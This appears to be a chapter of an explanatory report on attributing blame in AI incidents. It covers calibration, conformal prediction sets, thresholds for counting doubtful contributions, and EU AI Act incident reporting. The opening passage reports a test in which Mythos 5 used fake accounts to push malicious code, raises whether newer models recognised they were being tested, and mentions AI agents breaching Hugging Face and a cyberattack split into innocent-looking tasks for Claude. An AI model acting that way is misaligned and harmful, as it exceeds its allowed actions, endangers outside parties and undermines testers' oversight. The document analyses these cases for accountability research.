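The first row is also less certain than it looks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training is one reason the newer models showed restraint, while AISI cannot rule out that they recognised a test. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The same scenarios are evidence against treating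 Mythos 5 as the only defective component. It attempted the most serious step in 60% of runs, but five of the other seven models also attempted it at least occasionally, including an OpenAI model in 32% of runs.

Records are less helpful for deciding whether anyone should have foreseen the incident. AISI did not expect conduct this extensive and severe. Documents that Anthropic published with earlier models had already described both of the faults it identifies. One could argue that AISI should therefore have expected trouble, or that Anthropic should have insisted on stricter conditions before letting anyone test the model without safeguards. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, confirm that tasks are solvable, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs live. In its October post, AISI (2026) goes further, holding that a test environment must prevent harm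 however the model behaves. Under that standard, the tester would be at fault even if the model was badly trained.

No operator could have become a moral crumple zone, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The person closest to the outcome was a software maintainer who belonged to neither organisation, had not agreed to take part in a test, and refused to approve what the model submitted. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Much of the credit for the lack of harm therefore belongs to someone outside the system that both organisations were investigating.

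## How can an uncertain attribution be reported?

Shared records and repeated replays reduce uncertainty about an attribution but seldom remove it. Trace-based methods still often identify the wrong step, so an attribution reported without its uncertainty can mislead whoever acts on it. The investigator therefore has to choose how to report that uncertainty.

### One name, a list, probabilities or a set

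Suppose the company asks a diagnostic model which component made the decisive error in the forged payment. The model puts its suspicion at 0.50 for H, 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for the payment tool. The company could report this in four ways:

| Form | What the report contains | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| One name | H | How doubtful the answer is, or whom to check next |
| Ranked list | H, A, B, payment tool | Whether H is far ahead of A or barely ahead |
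| Probabilities | H 50%, A 30%, B 15%, payment tool 5% | Whether the percentages can be trusted |
| Set | H, A or B, from a method whose sets contain the right answer 90% of the time | Which of the three is likeliest |

A set can be read in two ways. In the table, it means that the right answer is probably one of the three, not that all three contributed. *VerifyMAS* uses lists in the other sense. It can name several agents for one failure because each contributed, and it names none if no agent can be identified with confidence. The two readings have very different consequences for the three, so a report should specify whether it means "H, A or B" or "H, A and B".

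Long lists of blamed agents can also score misleadingly well. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tried blaming every agent in every run of the Aegis benchmark. This strategy matched GPT-4.1 on micro-F1, a common score that balances finding the agents at fault against wrongly blaming others. It scored 19 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 when an answer had to name exactly the right agents.

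### Calibration

Probabilities are the most informative of the four forms, but only if they are calibrated. When a method is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, where lower is better. It groups answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses ten bands. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. The Brier score, where lower is also better, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same model scores 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, and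 would score 0.21 if it always gave 30%.

Language models can be very badly calibrated. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) used the probability a model assigned to its own words as its confidence in an answer. Across five combinations of model and data, the calibration error was 0.49 to 0.72. Even so, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in roughly 65–81% of pairs. When confidence scores are this poorly calibrated, it can still be worth reporting the ranking they give, without the percentages.

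One difficulty is that a model's certainty about its wording differs from the reliability of what it says. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) notes that a model can write a flawed step with high certainty and give a correct step a low probability because the step is unusual.

Asking the model directly for a probability may not help. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini estimate the probability that a given part of a failed run contained the critical mistake. On mathematics problems, the step it ranked highest was the one with the mistake 11.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for guessing.

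Calibration isn't sufficient either. If every failed run has ten steps and one decisive error, a method that gives each step a 10% chance of being the error is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find it.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction takes scores that may be badly calibrated and uses them to build sets with a known coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works on top of an existing model, so a company could apply it to whatever diagnostic method it already has:

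1. Collect n past failures in which somebody has labelled the decisive step. The scoring model must not have trained on them.
2. Score the labelled step in each one. The score should be low when a step looks guilty, so 1 minus the model's suspicion will do.
3. Choose α, the share of misses to accept. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
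4. When a new run fails, score all its steps and keep every step at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 past failures and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every step with a suspicion of at least 0.15. For a new run with six steps whose suspicions are 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.20, the set is steps 2, 4 and 6.

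The guarantee rests on **exchangeability**, which means that the 99 old failures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Imagine adding the score of the new run's true decisive step, which nobody knows, to the 99 old scores. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. In general,

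P(the set contains the true step) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

and rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1).

This argument holds even if the model is poor at spotting errors. The labelled steps will then have high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer and less precise, but doesn't reduce coverage. The number of past failures matters more. For 90% coverage the company needs at least nine. With only eight, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include the whole trace to be safe.

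### Unbroken stretches of a trace

Ordinary conformal prediction might return scattered steps, such as 3, 17 and 40. Feng and colleagues wanted consecutive steps instead, partly because these are easier for a person to debug. They also wanted to restart failed runs automatically from the first step in the set, and a stray early step would send the system back much too far.

Their methods score whole stretches, by adding up the suspicion of the steps and dividing by the length of the trace:

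- **Filtering from the left** discards steps from the start and keeps an ending. It works backwards from the last step and stops before the total would pass the threshold.
- **Filtering from the right** does the reverse and keeps a beginning.
- **Two-way filtering** keeps only the steps that survive both.

Calibration works as before, except that each past failure contributes the total for the shortest stretch that reaches its labelled step. For two-way filtering, each failure contributes the larger of the two totals.

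Whether these methods keep a step depends heavily on its position. In the six-step run, with a threshold of 0.9 before dividing by the length, filtering from the left keeps steps 3–6, filtering from the right keeps steps 1–5, and two-way filtering keeps steps 3–5. Step 2 is the most suspicious, but only filtering from the right keeps it.

The table shows how much of the trace each method removed on average at a target coverage of 80%. The mathematics runs come from DyLAN, one of the two agent systems tested, and contain planted errors.

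| Failed runs and scoring model | Ordinary | From the left | From the right | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 31% | 19% |
| Mathematics, mostly early errors, GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 10% | 64% | 17% |
| Mathematics, mostly early errors, fine-tuned model | 78% | 9% | 65% | 18% |
| Mathematics, mostly late errors, GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 53% | 20% | 40% |
| Mathematics, mostly late errors, fine-tuned model | 34% | 52% | 20% | 40% |

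On Who&When, the only one of these datasets with human labels, the best method was filtering from the right, which removed about 31% of the trace. That is a modest 11 percentage points more than discarding a random fifth of every trace, which would also give 80% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction did no better than random discarding.

Most of those 11 points probably come from knowing where errors tend to occur. Who&When's decisive errors are concentrated early in the run, which favours a method that keeps the beginning. The fine-tuned model found the exact step in 73.1% of mathematics runs, far more often than GPT-4o-mini, yet switching to it raised the removal rate for filtering from the right by only one point. Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage, because few companies have enough labelled failures to train a scorer. But it also means the model's analysis of the trace contributes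 little, and a rule like "check the first two-thirds" might do nearly as well. With a good scorer and mostly early errors, ordinary conformal prediction narrowed the search most, though it can leave gaps between the steps it keeps.

The sets allowed Feng and colleagues to choose a coverage level, but restarting runs from them brought no clear benefit. The researchers sampled 100 failures from each of three groups of mathematics runs, with mostly early, middle or late errors, and restarted the agents with the failed attempt in view and instructions to avoid its mistakes. The agents succeeded in 77%, 68% and 75% of runs when they started from the first step kept by left filtering, and in 76%, 67% and 71% when they started from the single most suspected step. Each difference is within one standard deviation. The single guess also went back far enough to include the decisive error in 86% of runs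 with middle or late errors, against 81–82% for left filtering.

Filtering from the right is the best method on Who&When, but it cannot help with restarts. The stretch of steps it keeps always begins at step 1, so restarting from there means repeating the whole task.

### Where the guarantee stops

Coverage of 90% is an average over many failures. Suppose 80% of a company's failures occur in short runs, where coverage is 95%, and 20% occur in long runs, where coverage is 70%. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but an engineer with a long run should trust the set much less. The engineer therefore can't quote 90% as the probability that a particular set contains the culprit. The company could calibrate long runs separately if it has enough labelled ones.

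Exchangeability fails whenever new failures differ systematically from old ones. A new model version, a new tool or a new kind of fraud can cause this. Repairs can too, because once engineers fix the faults they find using the sets, later failures will have other causes. If the forged payment is the company's first fraud, a threshold based on its past software errors provides no guarantee for that case.

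Planted errors are an easy source of calibration data, but a particularly risky one. Xu and Gao found that in one system from the benchmark Who&When Pro, planting an error left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a judge could use that gap to find the step without understanding it. Models fine-tuned on that system's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When they added task-related reasoning after the faulty step, the fine-tuned models lost 31–99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9. A threshold calibrated on traces with this clue would carry no guarantee for natural failures, which lack it.

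Coverage is also measured against labels, which can be wrong and which experts often disagree about. If sets contain the labelled step 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong, the sets could contain the true step as little as 70% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) describes a variant for ambiguous cases, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which enters each past case several times with different plausible labels. This accounts for the experts' disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

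The method of Feng and colleagues assumes that each failure has one decisive error. They suggest, but do not test, an extension that instead guarantees recall, the share of all the errors in a run that the set contains. Each past failure would contribute the lowest threshold at which its set includes, say, 80% of the labelled errors, and the rest of the method would stay the same. The choice of recall level would matter a lot for the forged payment, because if the labelled errors were A's entry and B's entry, a set containing only A's would have a recall of 50%. Requiring every error makes such omissions rarer but the sets longer, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

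### Do people decide better with sets?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that these sets are of unclear value to a decision-maker, because a coverage guarantee has no simple connection to that person's goals. Someone deciding which agent to inspect first needs to know which agent is most likely at fault and how much time or money each inspection would take, and the set alone provides neither. The experiments so far concern labelling images and text, not tracing failures, so they are only indirect evidence.

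*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. The tasks were naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in Reddit comments and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set with roughly the same coverage as the top three. People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with top-three lists on every task, for example 59.1% against 55.4% on emotions. The conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

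No group in that trial saw only the model's best answer, so the trial does not show that a set is better than a single name. The model's best answer was more accurate than the participants on two of the three tasks, regardless of the help they had. It was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had corrupted 12 of the 16 with effects such as blur or frost, which made the model less reliable and broke exchangeability. The prediction sets grew larger and still contained the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted photographs.

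| Photographs | No help | Best answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and corrupted, about 30 labels in the set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and corrupted, about 91 labels in the set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, people's accuracy was three points higher with sets than with single answers, but the mix of photographs may explain that difference. On easy corrupted photographs, people were right 90% of the time with the single answer and 80% with the set. With a more ordinary mix that had fewer corrupted photographs, people could have done better with the single answer overall.

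Failure attribution is more like the hard photographs, since the model's best guess is usually wrong, and that favours reporting sets. But failure attribution also tends to produce long sets, and with about 91 labels people did no better than with no help. On hard photographs without corruption, people were 74% accurate with sets of about 8 labels and 53% accurate with sets of about 51. Some of that drop must be due to harder photographs, because the model produces longer sets for them. Still, a set that covers 69% of a long trace is unlikely to save an engineer much work.

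Longer sets also name more parties that did not cause the failure. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several medical experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. In a failure report, the unlikely entries may be people like H.

Anyone reporting a set must also decide whether readers may choose an answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with 2,751 people who labelled images. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could overrule it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could overrule the set seldom found the right label when the set lacked it, and more often chose a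 wrong label when the set contained the right one.

That rule makes sense for labelling thousands of images but is a bad one for assigning blame, because an investigator who must choose from the set will name the wrong component whenever the set omits the one at fault. Unlike the participants, an investigator can also test each candidate by replay or ask for another log. The set is therefore most useful as a list of candidates to check in order, and it should be reported with its ranking, its target coverage and a description of the failures used to set the threshold.

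The company may not have to settle on a single cause before acting. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* connects prediction sets to a cautious decision rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case result across the set. If the set contains H, A and B, confirming new accounts by telephone would help whichever of them was at fault, while retraining A would help only if it was A.

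## When should a doubtful contribution be counted?

Whatever precautions the company takes, it has to decide which components to list in its incident records. If it lists only those that certainly contributed, it may list none. Over-inclusion means counting a component as a contributor when it may have contributed but nobody has established that it did.

### The inclusion threshold

Let p be the probability that a component contributed. Call the cost of wrongly counting it c_include and the cost of wrongly leaving it out c_omit. Counting the component is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_include. Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × c_omit. Counting is therefore cheaper when

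(1 − p) × c_include < p × c_omit

which rearranges to

p > c_include / (c_include + c_omit)

The threshold for counting a contribution depends only on how harmful a wrong inclusion is relative to a wrong omission. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong omission is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. For training credit, a wrong inclusion is usually worse. If it is four times as harmful as a wrong omission, the threshold is 80%.

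Suppose a payment goes missing and exactly one of five components caused the loss. Their probabilities of being the cause are 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong inclusion and 9 for a wrong omission, the threshold for inclusion is 10%, and three components are above it.

| Suspects counted | Expected wrong inclusions | Chance of omitting the cause | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
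| First only | 0.50 | 50% | 5.0 |
| First two | 1.25 | 25% | 3.5 |
| First three | 2.10 | 10% | 3.0 |
| First four | 3.03 | 3% | 3.3 |
| All five | 4.00 | 0% | 4.0 |

A list of three names includes the cause 90% of the time, so it contains 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 wrong names on average. The 10% chance of omitting the cause, weighted by 9, adds 0.9, for a total of 3.0. Building a prediction set instead starts with choosing the coverage, and a target of 90% would give the same three names here.

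The rule also works when several components contributed, as long as the costs for each component can be added together. They can't if repairing A achieves nothing unless the company also repairs B, because the cost of omitting B then depends on whether A is on the list. The probabilities also have to be calibrated. If suspects that a model rates at 15% turn out to be the cause only 5% of the time, the third suspect should not be on the list.

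A threshold doesn't help when people agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as a cause. Everyone knows that A entered the forged account, but the probability p that A caused the loss is 0 under the but-for test and 1 under the older Halpern–Pearl definitions. The company has to choose a definition before it can estimate p.

### Why the counts cannot simply be added

A rule that makes sense for each incident can give a badly misleading total. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a component contributed to each of 100 incidents. If the company counts every contribution that is at least 10% likely, its records will show 100 contributions from that component, although it probably contributed to only about 15 of the incidents.

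The uncertainty around 15 depends on whether the incidents are related. If they are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 3.6, and the true number will usually be between 8 and 22. But if all 100 suspicions concern one possible bug, there may be a 15% chance that the component contributed to every incident and an 85% chance that it contributed to none. The true number is then either 0 or 100, although the expected number is still 15.

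The threshold can also hide contributions. If a component has an 8% chance of having contributed to each of 1,000 incidents, it never reaches the 10% threshold, so it never appears in the records. We would still expect it to have contributed to 80 incidents, far more than we would expect for the component that appears 100 times.

Totals also go wrong when several parties report the same harm, even if each report is accurate. If the company, the agents' supplier and the payment tool's vendor each report the full $60,000 loss, a regulator who adds up the reports gets $180,000.

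The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how easily one incident could be counted twice. Arnold and Llerena report that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed five days later that agents built on two of its models had been responsible, during an internal test. Counting either the disclosures or the models involved would give two breaches, when there was only one.

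### Confirmed, expected and upper counts

The remedy is to publish three numbers for each component:

- The **confirmed** count covers incidents in which the evidence establishes that the component contributed.
- The **expected** count is the sum of the component's probabilities over all incidents, with each confirmed case counting as 1.
- The **upper** count covers every incident in which nobody has ruled the component out.

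None of these depends on the inclusion threshold, which now decides only which cases somebody should examine. The numbers change as investigators work through the cases. In the example of 100 incidents at 15% each, the record might develop like this:

| Stage | Confirmed | Expected | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| After 40 reviews (6 confirmed, 34 cleared) | 6 | 15 | 66 |
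| After 100 reviews (14 confirmed, 86 cleared) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If investigators had instead confirmed 20 of the first 40, and had picked those 40 at random, the original 15% would clearly have been too low. Applying the new rate of 50% to the other 60 would raise the expected count to 50.

Each number should be reported with its evidence. For a confirmed case, the evidence might be a set of replays with a control. For a probability, it should include who or what made the estimate and how often such estimates have been right. All parties should also use the same identifier for each incident, so that three reports of the same $60,000 loss are counted as one loss with three possible contributors.

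Accountants already calculate something like the expected count. Under IAS 37, the international accounting standard for uncertain obligations, a company estimates the cost of a large group of warranties by weighting each possible cost by its probability. In the standard's example, minor defects in everything sold would cost 1 million to repair and major defects 4 million. The company expects no defects in 75% of its goods, minor ones in 20% and major ones in 5%. It records 400,000 (0.2 × 1 million + 0.05 × 4 million), although it doesn't know which customers will claim.

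### How drug regulators use suspicions

Drug regulators have collected reports of doubtful contributions for decades. Under ICH E2A, an international guideline from 1994, a harmful response to a drug in a clinical trial counts as a suspected reaction if a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility, meaning nobody can rule it out. For medicines on sale, the European Medicines Agency's rules treat a doctor's unprompted report as a suspected reaction even if the doctor gives no opinion on the cause. A report can name several drugs, and the standard electronic form labels each one as suspect, interacting or merely taken at the same time.

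Reviewers can then grade the link between the drug and the suspected reaction. The scale used with the World Health Organization's global database includes "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus categories for cases that need more data or that nobody can assess. A "certain" grade may need evidence that the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again. Stopping and restarting the drug is the closest medicine comes to a counterfactual replay, but doctors often can't do it safely.

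Regulators get useful information from weak reports mainly by comparing proportions. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis described the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

If 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 50,000 for other drugs, the ratio is 10% / 1% = 10. Evans and colleagues treated a ratio of at least 2 as a reason to look closer, provided there were at least three cases and the result passed a statistical test. Over-reporting largely cancels out of the ratio if people report every drug on equally thin suspicion, but not if publicity makes doctors suspect one drug in particular.

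A company could compare its agents in the same way. If 30% of the incidents that list agent A involve wrong account details, compared with 5% for other agents, the company should examine A even if no single listing is convincing.

Raw totals are much easier to misuse. The US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, accepts reports of health problems after vaccination whether or not the vaccine caused them, and providers had to report deaths after Covid-19 vaccination regardless of cause. Campaigners presented the number of death reports as the number of people the vaccines had killed, despite a warning on the database. This is a good reason to publish an expected count next to the upper one.

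### What the AI Act would count

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* extends this to indirect causes, such as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, or when a credit-scoring error leads a lender to refuse a loan. A human decision between the error and the harm therefore doesn't remove the link. But the guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors, so a provider could still argue that a careless approval was "unexpected".

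But the draft guidance defines causation with the but-for test, under which an incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Suppose an employer screens job applications with two AI systems from different providers and considers only applicants who pass both. If both systems reject the same ethnic group, each provider can argue that the exclusion would have happened without its own system. The words "in its concrete form" may help, because an authority could treat exclusion by two systems as a different event from exclusion by one, but the outcome would then depend heavily on how the authority reads that phrase.

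The draft also leaves the required probability unclear, using both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" for likely causes. If "more probable" means more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, which fits the inclusion rule only if missing a dangerous system is no worse than filing an unnecessary report. A 50% threshold could also defeat the purpose of early warning. If the five suspects in the earlier example came from five different providers, none would exceed 50% and nobody would have to report, whereas a 10% threshold would require three providers to report.

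A threshold applied to one incident at a time also misses harm that builds up. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent to Anthropic's Claude. They argue this would not clearly be reportable under the draft. They also want a route for reports by users, researchers and whistleblowers, who may notice a pattern that no single provider can see.

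**When the rules apply.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 73, which covers incident reporting. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that lawmakers did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design later changes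 significantly.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty, with its own code of practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For a death, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

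Providers using the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), mark each report as initial, follow-up or final. In a final report, they can conclude that the incident was not reportable. A regulator could therefore keep separate totals for open, confirmed and withdrawn cases.

The form is less suited to incidents with several providers. It has a space for reports under other laws but none for another provider's report of the same incident. The authority that receives a report assigns the reference number, and under the 2026 regulation some providers will report to the AI Office and others to national authorities. One incident could easily get two numbers. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so Commission staff could match the reports, but a shared identifier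 would be simpler.

### Emissions that several companies report

Companies that report greenhouse gases deliberately count the same emissions several times. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions in its supply chain, from raw materials to the use of its products.

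Suppose a haulier emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide while taking goods from a manufacturer to a retailer. The haulier reports the 10 tonnes under scope 1, and the manufacturer and the retailer can both report them under scope 3. If both do, the three reports add up to 30 tonnes. The protocol's 2011 standard for scope 3 allows this overlap because each company has some influence over the emissions and should have a reason to reduce them.

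This works because the scopes stay separate. Two companies that follow the same accounting approach should not both report one source under scope 1, so adding up scope 1 gives a total without duplicates. An incident register could likewise have two columns, "loss suffered" and "possibly involved". The party that lost the money would report the $60,000 in the first, and any firm whose component might have contributed would report it in the second. Only the first column would be added up. Deciding who suffered the loss is usually much easier than deciding who caused it, so the total would not have to wait for the attribution.

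The same standard allows several companies to accept responsibility for one tonne of emissions, but it is stricter about credit for reductions. When a reduction has a monetary value or earns credits in a reduction scheme, companies should avoid counting it twice and agree by contract who owns it, so that only one of them can sell the credit.

### Should credit face a higher threshold?

Financial accounting has a similar asymmetry. IAS 37 treats uncertain losses and uncertain gains differently, and "probable" in the standard means more likely than not:

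| How likely it is | Possible loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Record it | Record it |
| Probable | Record it, if a reliable estimate is possible | Describe it in the notes |
| Possible but not probable | Describe it in the notes | Leave it out |
| Remote | Leave it out | Leave it out |

Suppose the company has a 60% chance of owing its real supplier $5,000 for paying late, and a 60% chance of recovering the $60,000 from the fraudster's bank. It records the $5,000 as a loss now but mentions the $60,000 only in the notes.

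The usual justification for requiring stronger evidence of gains than of losses is that managers want to announce gains early and admit losses late, so the rules should counteract that tendency. AI suppliers have the same incentive. A supplier that wrongly gets credit for stopping a fraud may win a contract it doesn't deserve, whereas the company can always add a valid claim later. If a wrong inclusion is four times as harmful as a wrong omission, the supplier should have to show at least an 80% probability that its contribution was real.

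This argument works for credit that people claim for themselves, but it doesn't justify leaving doubtful benefits out of the company's own analysis. Suppose a component had a 15% chance of causing each of 100 losses and a 15% chance of preventing each of 100 others of the same size. If the company counts harms above a 10% threshold and benefits only above an 80% threshold, it will record 100 harms and no benefits, although the expected numbers are 15 and 15. A manager who reads only that record might remove a component that does as much good as harm.

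Who makes the claim therefore matters more than whether the outcome was good or bad. In the July 2026 test incident, the software maintainer who refused the model's submission had not asked for credit, but leaving out the refusal would have made the test look safer than it was. When deciding what to keep or repair, the company should use expected counts for both harm and benefit. It can reserve the higher threshold for claims that earn somebody money or reputation.

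Companies can also benefit from overstating harm. In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticised companies for recording excessive losses in good years and reversing them in bad ones to smooth their profits. Under IAS 37, uncertainty does not justify deliberately overstating liabilities. An AI developer could similarly attribute every doubtful incident to an old model version just before releasing a new one, and then advertise the apparent improvement.

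### The case against over-inclusion

Including too many doubtful reports can make a team less likely to find faults it would otherwise catch. Suppose a team can examine 100 reports a month and receives exactly 100, of which 20 concern real faults. Lowering the threshold for inclusion then adds 300 reports, of which 6 concern real faults. If the team picks 100 of the 400 at random, it finds 6.5 real faults on average, down from 20.

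Something like this happened with cancer drugs. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its rules to discourage urgent safety reports without evidence of a causal link, but companies evidently kept sending them. Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited 160 urgent safety reports from drug trials and found in 2016 that only 22 were informative.

Companies may do this because they consider their own costs and not society's. In a 2011 study of banks' reports of suspected money laundering, the economist Előd Takáts argued that heavy fines for missed cases lead banks to report transactions they barely suspect, which makes it harder for the authorities to find the serious ones. He called this "crying wolf" and proposed, among other remedies, charging banks a fee for each report, which would raise c_include in the inclusion rule.

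The opposite can happen when missed reports rarely come to light. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), failing to report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a report may lead to a recall or a ban on sales, and the authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days. Suppose a report would cost a provider €900,000 in investigations and lost sales, while staying silent carries a 1% chance of a €10 million fine, an expected cost of €100,000. The provider's own threshold for reporting is then 900,000 / (900,000 + 100,000) = 90%. The law may require only a reasonable likelihood, but this provider saves money by waiting until it is 90% sure.

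When a report names five components that may have caused a failure, responsibility is diluted because each supplier can point to the other four. If the list is unranked, the supplier of the most likely cause benefits most, because a component with a 50% probability of being the cause looks no worse than one with a 3% probability. Publishing the probabilities removes most of this advantage.

In the five-suspect example, at least two of the three names on the best list are suspected unfairly. A needless inspection does no lasting harm to a software tool, but H might lose a promotion because of one.

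The standard reply is that a component can be counted for review without being blamed. The Commission's draft form includes a declaration that submitting a report does not mean concluding that the system caused or contributed to the incident. For general-purpose models, the Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

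Experience with American doctors suggests that people may fear being recorded even when the record doesn't imply fault. US law requires insurers to report malpractice payments to a national database, which hospitals must check before letting a doctor practise. Under the same law, a settlement creates no presumption of malpractice. Even so, Waters and colleagues found in 2003 that doctors and their insurers had become less likely to settle claims, especially small ones, after the database opened. Doctors evidently expected hospitals to hold an entry against them despite the legal rule.

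People who fear blame report less. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes and filed about 15 incident reports a year. In the first year after a new law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, controllers filed more than 900, presumably about the kinds of incidents they had been seeing all along.

Companies can hide an incident by keeping poor records as well as by staying silent. If a regulator publishes only confirmed counts, a supplier with no logs will look safer than one whose faults are documented in its logs. The upper count corrects this, because nobody can rule out a component without evidence. Article 73 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) also addresses the problem by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that might affect the investigation. The draft guidance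 gives software updates and changes to log files as examples.

These objections apply most strongly to long, unranked lists that anyone can use for any purpose. If the team with 400 reports examines the most probable ones first, it should still find most of the 20 real faults it found before, and it loses only the time spent sorting the rest. A low official threshold also doesn't always produce too many reports. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of suspected drug reactions and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

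A low threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding what to examine, as long as investigators keep a probability attached to each suspicion and remove the ones they disprove. The Danish and American cases suggest that access to the record also matters, because H may tell investigators less if an employer can use a 15% suspicion in a pay review.

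## Who should pay when the cause cannot be proved?

A 15% chance that a component caused the harm can justify inspecting it, but a court usually needs more than 50% before it makes anyone pay. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) sets out the ordinary rule. The person seeking compensation must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. If the probability is above 50%, the court treats causation as proved and awards full damages; otherwise it awards nothing.

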